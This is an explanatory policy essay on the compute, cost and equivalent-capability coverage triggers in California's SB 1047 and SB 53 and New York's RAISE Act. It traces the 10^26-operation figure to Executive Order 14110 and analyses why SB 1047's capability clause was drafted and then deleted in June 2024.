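# Compute, cost and equivalent-capability criteria in California and New York frontier AI bills

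## What is a coverage trigger, and where did the figure of 10^26 operations come from?

Frontier AI laws impose safety and disclosure duties on companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the United States, the states acted before Congress. California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. A narrower successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) became law in December 2025, was rewritten early in 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank.

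A coverage trigger is the test in a law that decides whether its duties apply to a model or company. The trigger in the California and New York bills, usually combined with other tests, is the use of 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations to train a model.

A frontier AI law needs a coverage trigger because most AI models do things like sort photographs or filter spam, and nobody proposes safety audits for them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from the premise that a law can reduce the dangers of capable AI only if it first identifies the models that pose them. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of SB 1047 for an April hearing, describes the duties that the bill then placed only on developers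 of covered models. Before training such a model, a developer had to determine whether it could exclude "hazardous capabilities", such as significant help in making a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury; otherwise, it needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. Penalties ran up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

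A test that is too broad covers universities and small firms that pose little danger, and it gives the regulator too much paperwork. The European Union's threshold is a tenth of the American one. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated that between 25 and 2,007 models would exceed the EU threshold at dates between August 2025 and August 2026. They recommend that regulators aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead.

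If a coverage test is too narrow, a dangerous model escapes every duty in the statute. A badly chosen test can miss dangerous models and also burden safe ones. A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce made this complaint about SB 1047, telling the committee that the bill equated size with risk and would therefore miss small malicious models while regulating large, responsibly built ones. The coalition was lobbying against the bill, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives. Any measurement used as a proxy for danger will misclassify models when it doesn't match the danger they pose.

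### What a trigger can look at

Legislators can base a trigger on a model's inputs, its capabilities, or its developer. An input trigger is based on the number of operations used to train the model, or on what those operations cost in dollars. A capability-based trigger depends on what the model can do, as shown by tests or benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that researchers use to score and compare models. A company trigger depends on the developer rather than the model, and is most often based on revenue.

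Each of these criteria has a different weakness. A developer knows a model's operation count from its own planning, before the model exists, but the count is only a proxy for what legislators worry about. A capability score is a closer measure, but it requires a finished model and someone with the authority to choose the tests. Revenue is easy to audit but gives a regulator no information about any particular model.

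Drafters can also combine triggers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, covers a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish some basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

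### Counting the operations

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not counting those used to run it afterwards.

For a language model the total is surprisingly easy to estimate. The model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. It learns from text that its developers have cut into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For each token, the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. It then works backward to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. Hence the rule of thumb:

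training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben and colleagues apply the rule to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more. To pass 10^26 with a model of that size, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

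Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieved. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of close to 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would take about 177 days to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which Elon Musk's company xAI had running by July 2024, would take about 29 days. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two. That is good for an estimate but less suitable for a legal threshold, since a model estimated at 7 × 10^25 by one method could come out at 1.4 × 10^26 by the other.

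The threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed, though people confuse the two. For example, Inside Global Tech, a blog from the law firm Covington, described SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, a speed far beyond any existing machine.

Two common techniques, fine-tuning and knowledge distillation, make the operation count harder to interpret. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model, and it can take very few operations compared with the original training. When the Allen Institute for AI adapted a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, the stage that taught it to favor more useful answers took about 5 × 10^20 operations. The original training had taken nearly a hundred thousand times as many. Knowledge distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. The student can be much more capable than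 its own operation count would suggest, because most of the computation went into training the teacher. Erben and colleagues would not count the teacher's training toward the student's total. New York's legislators saw this gap and included a separate test for distilled models in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed.

### A stopgap in a federal order

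The figure of 10^26 operations in the state bills comes from Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on what the order called "dual-use foundation models". The reports were to cover the companies' training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

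The order defined these models largely by capability. The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A company could hardly tell from this definition whether it had to file a report, so Biden told the Secretary to draw up technical conditions and update them regularly, and set interim figures. The reporting duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the figure was 10^23. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends,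 also describes both figures as interim.

In the order, 10^26 was a placeholder, and a company that crossed it had to send the government information. SB 1047 used the same number to determine whether a developer faced perjury charges, shutdown requirements and penalties scaled to the cost of its model. The order's threshold for models trained on biological data was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, which implies that a model's danger depends on its training data as well as the number of operations. The state drafters adopted only the 10^26 threshold.

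President Donald Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, 15 months after it was issued, according to Longterm Wiki's *US Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act nonetheless adopted its figure of 10^26 operations, although no federal rule backed it any longer.

The European Union had meanwhile set a threshold of 10^25 operations in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act uses its threshold slightly differently. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 has "high-impact capabilities", defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capability. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25, is above the European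 threshold and below the American one. Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, arguing that the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

### Why drafters liked compute

SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began, when there was no model to test, which largely explains why it used compute as a trigger. Developers have to budget for computing power in advance, so they know roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for the metric, arguing that compute is quantifiable, that developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it, and that it correlates with capability and risk. The paper defends compute only as an initial filter, calling it the most suitable metric currently available for finding models that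 deserve "regulatory oversight and further scrutiny".

Training compute correlates with capability, within limits. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs were associated with fewer errors in predicting the next token. Compute also partly predicts a model's average score across many tasks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

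Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, made the same distinction when he explained the figure to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. He wrote that average performance is predictably related to the number of operations used in training, while performance on an individual task tends to rise less predictably. The largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations. Safety tests suggested that those models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might. He therefore considered it prudent to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations before release, because without testing nobody could rule out that the next generation would be dangerous.

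On this reasoning, 10^26 marks a point safely beyond any model yet examined, not the point at which models become dangerous. The committee's staff named GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models, but by Wiener's own figures the largest models of the day used about a tenth of that compute, and the bill was aimed at their successors.

Wiener's own caveat points to a weakness in this argument. The harms that SB 1047 targeted, such as help with a chemical weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, come from particular abilities, and compute predicts those abilities worst. The count can therefore justify an order to test a model, but it can't replace the test. The argument also weakens over time, because a threshold set just above the largest models of 2024 loses its rationale once developers have trained and tested models above it. The industry coalition predicted that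 the threshold would be obsolete within a year. Wiener's bill partly addressed this with an additional clause for models of similar performance, though the committee's staff found the clause's wording unclear.

### The three bills in order

SB 1047 lost support in the Senate, which first passed it by 32 votes to 1. Wiener amended the bill heavily in August 2024 in response to industry advice, dropping the perjury penalty among other things, and the Senate's final vote was 30 to 9 (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). He signed SB 53 exactly a year later, after final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan, 2025, *CA SB53*).

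New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Her signature was conditional on a chapter amendment (New York's term for a follow-up law that changes a newly signed one), which lawmakers had agreed to pass, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the final version's effective date. Registration for large developers had opened by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

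| Bill | Introduced | Passed legislature | Governor's action | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | February 7, 2024 | August 28–29, 2024 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Never |
| SB 53 (California) | January 7, 2025 | September 12–13, 2025 | Signed September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 27, 2025 (Senate bill) | June 2025 | Signed December 19, 2025; amendment signed March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

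## How would SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause have worked?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a law based only on the number of operations would miss a growing number of capable models each year. To account for this, Senator Wiener included an equivalent-capability clause in the first draft of SB 1047, alongside the threshold of 10^26 operations. The clause covered models expected to perform similarly to one above the threshold. It stayed in the bill from February 2024 until the amendments of June 5, though its wording changed.

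### The February definition

In the bill that Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024, a model counted as a "covered model" if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also counted if it "could reasonably be expected" to perform similarly to such a model on benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art foundation models (large general-purpose models like GPT-4). The bill left this determination to industry best practices and "relevant standard setting organizations", but did not make clear whether they would determine which benchmarks to use, how close a score had to be, or both.

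Another provision covered a model with "capability below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" if its general capability was otherwise similar. This was presumably meant to stop a developer from training a model to fail, say, a mathematics test and then arguing that it no longer matched the frontier. But the February text set no threshold on any benchmark, so the provision had no "relevant threshold" to refer to.

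This clause gave capability more weight than any of the bill's other definitions. A developer could have used 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, and still have come under the law if its model looked likely to match a much larger one. The clause required only "similar" performance, so, read literally, it left out a model trained with little compute that performed far better than the larger one.

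### The April definition

By April 16, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had the compute test and the equivalent-capability clause in separate paragraphs. The compute test now covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of year. The equivalent-capability clause covered a model whose training compute was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected" to match or beat a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. The comparison still used common benchmarks of general performance.

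| | February 7 text | April 16 text |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | More than 10^26 operations in any year |
| Equivalent-capability clause | Similar expected performance on common benchmarks | Enough training compute to expect performance similar to or greater than that of a 10^26 model of 2024 |
| Who settles the benchmarks | Industry best practices and standard-setting organizations | Not specified |
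| Shortfall on one benchmark | Still covered if general capability is similar | No separate provision |

The clause predates April. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted it from the March 20 draft and explained that it was meant to keep models powerful enough to cause critical harms covered by the law as training became more efficient.

The February text covered a model that could reasonably be expected to perform well on any basis, but the April rewrite also required that expectation to rest on the quantity of computing power. Suppose a company uses knowledge distillation to train a small model with 10^24 operations and expects it to match a 10^26 model of 2024. The February definition covers the small model. Under the April definition, the company could argue that 10^24 operations are far too few to justify that expectation, and that the small model's ability comes from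 the model it was distilled from.

A regulator could have replied that the clause takes the developer's methods into account. It must make some allowance for them, because otherwise no quantity of compute below 10^26 operations could match the 2024 comparison and the clause would cover nothing. The wording leaves unclear whether that allowance extends beyond better training techniques to borrowing from a stronger model.

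### Why "in 2024" was a mistake in one place and essential in another

The March 20 draft used the words "in 2024" in both the compute test and the equivalent-capability clause. They make little sense in the compute test because, read literally, they limit it to models trained during 2024, and a California law passed that year would ordinarily have taken effect in January 2025. A model trained in 2026 with 10^27 operations would not have met the compute test, so the law would have covered it only if its expected performance met the equivalent-capability clause.

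The committee's staff explained in a footnote that the drafters had meant to remove the words from the compute test in an earlier round of amendments, and that Wiener had agreed to delete them. The committee approved the bill with amendments on April 2, and the Senate amended it on April 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The April 16 text marks its changes from the April 8 version and marks none here, so the error was gone by April 8.

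In the equivalent-capability clause, by contrast, the year does most of the work. Write P(C, t) for the benchmark performance that a developer can expect from C operations using the methods of year t. The April clause covers a model when

P(C, t) ≥ P(10^26, 2024), or comes close to it.

The right-hand side never changes. The left-hand side rises with C, but it also rises with t, because later methods get more from each operation. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor g every year, the clause works like a compute threshold that sinks:

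threshold in year t = 10^26 ÷ g^(t − 2024)

The table below shows this calculation for two made-up rates, with the required compute falling to a half (g = 2) or a third (g = 3) each year.

| Year of training | Threshold if g = 2 | Threshold if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

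Without a specified year, the comparison would have been with a model trained on 10^26 operations using current methods. A developer with ordinary methods could match that model only by using about 10^26 operations, which the compute test already covered. The clause would therefore have extended coverage only to developers with unusually efficient methods.

A plain compute threshold, by contrast, weakens over time. The threshold stays at 10^26 operations while the performance achievable with that much compute rises, so the models just below it become more capable each year. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the law had previously strengthened over time but would weaken after the amendments.

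The falling threshold would also have affected companies that rent out computing power. The drafts required the operator of a large computing cluster to collect a customer's identity, payment details and business purpose whenever the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The smallest cluster under this rule could perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, it would need about 11.6 days for 10^26 operations and 2.3 days for 2 × 10^25. As the threshold fell, the rule would have covered shorter rentals, and operators would have had to judge which ones qualified without knowing how efficiently the customer trained its models.

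Wiener's description of the bill doesn't quite fit this. At an April 23 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), he told senators that the bill applied to models above 10^26 operations "or a system of similar capability", which would cost over $100 million to train. That was a fair figure for a 10^26 model at the time, but the clause was meant to cover cheaper models with the same capability. At the same price per operation, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would cost about $20 million.

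### A hypothetical model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company plans in 2026 to train a model with 150 billion parameters on 22 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training will take 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^13), or about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is a fifth of the compute test's threshold, so that test doesn't apply. Whether the equivalent-capability clause applies depends on how much training methods have improved since 2024. At the slower rate in the table, the training run is just under the 2026 threshold, and at the faster rate it is well over.

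SB 1047 would have required safeguards for covered models to be in place before training began, so a company would have needed to know by then whether its model was covered. But the definition was in the past tense and covered a model that "was trained" with enough compute. A planned model has no scores, so the company would have had to forecast them.

To apply the clause, a company would first have to find out how well a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 performs. As far as Wiener knew, nobody had yet built such a model. If developers did build some that year, the company would need to learn which models had passed 10^26 operations, and their makers might not disclose this. If nobody did, it would have to extrapolate from smaller models.

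The developer must then forecast its own model's scores, which it can do by training a series of much smaller models and extending the trend. The clause sensibly relied on benchmarks of *general* performance, which is what developers can forecast best.

Suppose the 2024 comparison model scores 80 percent on a general-knowledge exam, 60 on mathematics and 40 on programming. The company forecasts 82, 57 and 41 for its own model, give or take 4 points on each. Both sets of scores average 60. On any natural reading, these performances are similar, so the company should treat its model as covered.

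If the company had instead forecast an average of 50 and the finished model averaged 61, the model's status would have been unclear, because the drafts contained no rule for reclassifying a model that turned out better than its developer had expected. The model may never have been covered, since the forecast was reasonable when the company made it. Or it may have become covered when the scores came in, after the company had already missed every duty that applied before training.

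The company could avoid these questions by starting from someone else's model. The duties fell on developers of "nonderivative" models, and a modified copy of an existing model was derivative. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explains that the developer of a derivative model had no duties, since they all fell on the original developer, and remarks that the term needed a clearer definition. Meta used about 4 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B. A company that added another 2 × 10^25 might well have met the capability criterion and still have argued that its model was derivative. Under the California Legislature's June 5 text, a fine-tuned model stopped being derivative once the added compute exceeded 25 percent of the original training compute, and in this example it is 50 percent. But the same amendments removed the equivalent-capability clause.

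### Benchmarks as a way out

These drafts also used capability comparison to exempt models from most of the bill's duties. The February text called this exemption a "positive safety determination", meaning the developer had found that it could rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. By April 16 the bill called it a "limited duty exemption" and said the developer "may", rather than "shall", consider whether its model qualified.

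A developer could claim the exemption after training, based on its own capability tests, or before training, by comparing the planned model with another model. For the comparison, the February text required the planned model to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model that already had a positive safety determination or a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The April text added that the planned model must not have greater general capability than the comparison model. The developer then had to send its certification to the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created.

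The 2026 company could have used this route. Suppose a competitor has trained a larger model, tested it and obtained an exemption, and that this model scores 88, 70 and 55. The company's forecasts of 82, 57 and 41 are lower on every test, so it can file its certification and train without the special safeguards. If the company's programming forecast were 56 instead of 41, it would not qualify, because 56 is one point above the competitor's score, even though its average would be 65 against the competitor's 71. The company would have to put the safeguards in place, then train the model and test it.

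The drafters thus made it easier for a model to be covered by the law than to be exempted. A model was covered if its *general* performance was similar, but it was exempt before training only if its performance would be lower on *every* relevant benchmark. This is a defensible choice for a safety law, since wrongly exempting a dangerous model does more harm than testing a harmless one. But it makes the exemption sensitive to noise, because the more benchmarks count as relevant, the more likely a weaker model is to score higher on one of them by chance.

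Covered models were supposed to be stronger than non-covered ones, so comparison with a non-covered model made sense only for a model that the compute test had brought in. A developer might spend more than 10^26 operations wastefully, or on a narrow task, and end up with something weaker than many smaller models. The comparison corrected for cases like this, where the operation count overstated a model's capability. Comparison with an exempt model was useful to many more developers, because only those at the frontier had to do the full testing. Anyone training a weaker model could rely on their result, and others could rely on that model in turn. Each model in the chain had to score below the one before, so no model exempted this way could score above the one that a developer had actually tested.

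Mowshowitz thought this handled false positives very well, since a developer behind the frontier of non-hazardous models only had to point that out. The industry coalition that opposed the bill objected that a developer had to train a model to test it, but couldn't train the model without first ruling out hazardous capabilities. The committee's staff answered that this misread the bill, which only required a developer to determine *whether* it could rule them out. If it couldn't, it could still train the model with the safeguards in place. The staff were probably right about the text, but they also expected most developers to be unable to make the determination before training, so in their view the early exemption would have been fairly rare.

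A more serious weakness of the comparison was the assumption that a model with lower general scores is also less dangerous. A model trained mainly on biological data could score below an exempt chatbot on every common benchmark and still be better at designing a pathogen. The only protection against this was a separate rule that an "unreasonable" exemption did not relieve a developer of its duties. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk, including one that another developer of a comparable model had already identified.

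The exemption briefly outlasted the equivalent-capability clause. The June 5 text required "equal or lesser general capability" for the exemption. Amendments proposed by a California Assembly committee then eliminated it.

### What the clause left open

The clause relied on "commonly used" benchmarks without naming them, and these change over time because researchers drop a test once the best models answer nearly all of it correctly. By 2026, a developer might have found that its model and the 2024 comparison model both scored close to 100 percent on the old tests, while nobody had run the 2024 model on the new ones. Developers would have had to keep finding new ways to measure their models against the fixed 2024 standard.

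It was also unclear who would choose the benchmarks. The February text pointed to industry practice and standard-setting organizations, but the March and April texts dropped those words, and the committee's staff asked who would decide. Wiener promised to make the definition clearer. At the April 23 hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, he listed an amendment that authorized the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on whether a model was covered or exempt. Guidance would have helped, but the developer would still have made the first decision, which the Attorney General could have challenged in court.

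The clause did not define how close a model's performance had to be to count as "similar". In the example above, the company's forecast was 3 points short in mathematics and level on average. If every score had been 6 points short, lawyers could have argued either side. The clause also did not specify which model to compare against. It referred only to "an" artificial intelligence model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and such models could differ widely depending on their developers' skill. Few later models would have matched the best of them for a while, but if any of them could serve as the comparison, a single poorly trained model could have lowered the threshold for every developer.

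Developers would have borne most of the risk of error. Under the April text, a company that claimed an exemption wrongly but in good faith would have remained in compliance if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. A company that wrongly concluded that its model wasn't covered had no such protection. It would have had to persuade a court that its forecast had been reasonable.

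## Why was the equivalent-capability clause removed in June 2024?

On June 5, 2024, two weeks after the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, Senator Wiener deleted the equivalent-capability clause, which covered models based on their expected performance. The amended text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations and that much computing power would have cost over $100 million at market prices.

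Trade associations had been calling the clause vague since the spring, and Senate committee staff partly agreed. Smaller developers worried that the bill would apply to them too.

### The complaint about clarity

In their analysis for the April 2 hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff accepted that systems that keep changing are difficult to define, but found that this definition "suffers from a lack of clarity". For example, they noted that it was unclear who would choose the benchmarks. They also thought that too many of the bill's definitions depended on what was "reasonable". The clause did too, since it covered models that "could reasonably be expected" to match a larger one. The staff noted Wiener's promise to clarify the definition and did not recommend deleting the clause.

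The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce was harsher. In a May 8 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), ten trade groups quoted the clause and complained of "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice". They had sent the same sentence to the Judiciary Committee weeks earlier. The groups still described the compute test as limited to 2024, though Wiener had removed those words a month before. Their complaint about the clause still applied because its wording hadn't changed since March.

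Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, answered the general charge of vagueness on May 20. He argued that California law already required developers to take reasonable care not to cause harm, and that the bill made this broad duty more specific. This is a fair defense of the bill's safety duties, but it works less well for the definition of a covered model. A company can tolerate some uncertainty about how thoroughly it must test a model, but it needs to know whether the law applies to it.

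The coalition's prediction that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year is a better argument against a fixed operation count than against the clause, which allowed for more efficient training. But a threshold can become obsolete either by missing small models that have become dangerous or by covering large models that have become ordinary. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a June 2024 account of the amendments, critics worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations. The clause did not address that concern, since it could only add models to those the compute test already covered.

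The coalition objected that size is a poor measure of risk. That objection also applied to the equivalent-capability clause, because general performance is an imperfect guide to danger too. But the June amendments made the problem worse by leaving a definition based entirely on computing power and its price. The coalition wanted lawmakers to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and rewording the clause would not have met that demand.

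### The fear that small models would be next

MultiState also reports a concern that the clause could in time "ensnare smaller models". The arithmetic supports this concern. In 2024, training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million. If the compute needed for a given performance had halved every year, the clause would by 2028 have covered a model trained with about 6 × 10^24 operations. Training it would cost about $6 million at 2024 prices, which many start-ups could afford. If the compute needed had fallen to a third every year, the cost would have been about $1.2 million.

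In his letter, Wiener told open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify, that only models more powerful than any in existence would face requirements. That was accurate in May 2024. But the clause would have kept comparing new models with those of 2024, so by 2028 it could have covered models that were ordinary for their time.

Supporters' answer was the limited duty exemption, which a start-up in 2028 could have claimed by pointing to a larger exempt model that scored higher on every relevant benchmark. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this left such companies with minimal paperwork, and he accused the bill's critics of willfully misrepresenting the exemption.

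The coalition considered the exemption nearly worthless. In its letter, it dismissed the April change from a "positive safety determination" as "a distinction without a difference". It also complained that nobody could tell how close to a hazardous capability was too close, or how large a "reasonable margin for safety" had to be. These were serious questions for a frontier company, which had to test its own model, but they mattered much less to a start-up that could rely on another company's result.

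Still, the exemption reduced the burden on small developers more than their uncertainty. To use it, a start-up would first have had to work out that the law covered it, then follow the applicable guidance and certify under penalty of perjury that its model qualified. Investors would prefer that the law not apply to the start-up at all.

The clause was probably a secondary concern for many open-source developers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, published two days after the amendments, describes an open letter from the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many start-ups. Deleting the clause did not address the Alliance's complaint that the bill would penalize companies for releasing models openly, even though they have little or no control over what others do with a downloaded model.

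### What Wiener said and what others inferred

Wiener gave his reasons in the May 20 letter, before he made the change. He acknowledged "good faith concerns" that the bill might burden the smaller developers and academic researchers it was supposed to protect. He wanted anyone not spending enough to train a frontier model from scratch to "have clarity that they will face no new requirements". He wrote that he had been meeting with people from start-ups, universities and the open-source community, and was considering changes to the definition of a covered model.

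He announced the new definition at a town hall shortly before the amendments. He said "We're not looking to cover startups" and that he wanted the bill to be "light touch", according to *Wiener*, a report by the AI news outlet Transformer. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the same audience that the definition was aimed at "a very narrow group of developers" that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

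These are reasons for sparing small companies. Wiener did not argue in the letter that benchmarks were unreliable or that capability was the wrong thing to measure. Transformer reported the change as a cost requirement added to the compute test and did not mention the equivalent-capability clause.

The cost requirement still explains much of the deletion. At 2024 prices, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would generally have cost less than $100 million. If Wiener had kept the clause but applied the $100 million minimum to every covered model, the minimum would have excluded nearly every model the clause was meant to catch. The clause would have made sense only with a much lower minimum, such as $10 million, which would have weakened the promise to start-ups.

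The deletion also brought the bill into line with its supporters' description of it. Wiener had said in his April testimony and his May letter that every covered model would cost over $100 million, including those covered because of their capability. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the campaign for the bill, gives the new test in its summary, but a later answer still uses the old definition, which includes "other models with similar capabilities", and gives the same cost for them.

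Mowshowitz attributed the change to pressure. He found it "mind boggling" that a bill could pass the Senate so easily and that lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims" could then make its author feel bullied into weakening it. Wiener did say he was responding to criticism from developers, and MultiState describes the amendments as a response to industry feedback. Wiener also complained in his letter about inaccurate and inflammatory posts on social media. But he presented the concerns about small developers as legitimate, and Mowshowitz only inferred that he gave in against his own judgment.

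Governor Newsom may also have influenced the decision. Transformer reported that in the week of the town hall he avoided taking a position on the bill but said he worried about over-regulation. Wiener would eventually need Newsom's signature, so he had a motive to narrow the bill, though he did not cite this as a reason.

Wiener may have hoped that removing the clause would win over the trade associations, but the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, still opposed the bill when it reached its first Assembly committee on June 18.

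### From "or" to "and"

Mowshowitz called the new definition "The Big Flip". Until June, the bill had covered a model that met either of two tests:

training compute > 10^26 operations, **or** performance similar to or greater than that of a 10^26 model of 2024

After the amendments, a model had to meet both of these:

training compute > 10^26 operations, **and** compute cost > $100 million

Wiener narrowed the bill in two ways. He deleted the equivalent-capability test, which could only add models because it was joined to the compute test by "or". He also introduced a cost test, which could only remove models because it was joined by "and".

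Mowshowitz objected that the bill would now weaken with time, but he hoped the change would have little practical effect. The largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a training run, so they would remain covered. A company that spent less would be training a model weaker than an existing one, and under the old text it could have claimed an exemption anyway. He also saw a political advantage, because opponents could no longer plausibly claim that the bill would burden academics and small businesses.

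This reassurance holds only if the larger model is safe. Suppose that in 2025 a leading company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and finds that it can help with a biological weapon, so the company has to keep its safeguards in place. If the compute needed for the same performance falls by two-thirds each year, a competitor could match that model in 2027 with about 5.6 × 10^25 operations. The April text would have covered the competitor's model and given it no easy exemption, because the model it matched was hazardous. Under the June text, the competitor would have had no duties. The deletion therefore mattered most once dangerous capabilities had appeared and could be reproduced with less compute, which is the situation the bill was written to prevent.

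### Could Wiener have repaired the clause?

A few more words would have fixed some of the clause's defects. The bill could have specified a comparison with the *best* performance achievable in 2024 with 10^26 operations, so that one badly trained model couldn't lower the standard for everyone. It could also have defined "similar" as a score within a stated number of points.

Choosing the benchmarks was harder. A list written into the statute would have given developers certainty at first, but the legislature would have had to amend it whenever researchers moved on to new tests. Neither the Judiciary Committee's staff nor the coalition's letter proposed such a list.

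An agency could have kept such a list up to date, and Wiener had already taken a step toward this. According to SIIA's copy of the coalition letter, the April 30 draft required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance by July 1, 2026. The guidance had to include technical thresholds for deciding which models were covered, and thresholds and benchmarks for deciding which were exempt. Since the exemption used the same benchmarks as the definition of a covered model, one list could have served both purposes.

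The timetable was slow, though. The first guidance would ordinarily have been due 18 months after the law took effect, and the Division then had to update it only every two years. If the compute needed to match the 2024 model fell to a third each year, it would fall to a ninth between updates.

The coalition dismissed this change, writing that none of the recent amendments eased its concerns and that the Division's additional responsibilities were among the changes that made the bill worse. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to finish its own work first. The coalition was thus demanding certainty while opposing the state office that could have provided it, which makes sense given its main argument that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

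Wiener could also have let the state designate models of equivalent capability, as the European Commission can. A start-up could then have assumed that it was outside the law until the state told it otherwise. But an agency can judge a model's capability reliably only after training, and many of SB 1047's duties began before training. A designated developer would have had to adopt the safeguards late, after the period in which a thief could have stolen an unprotected model.

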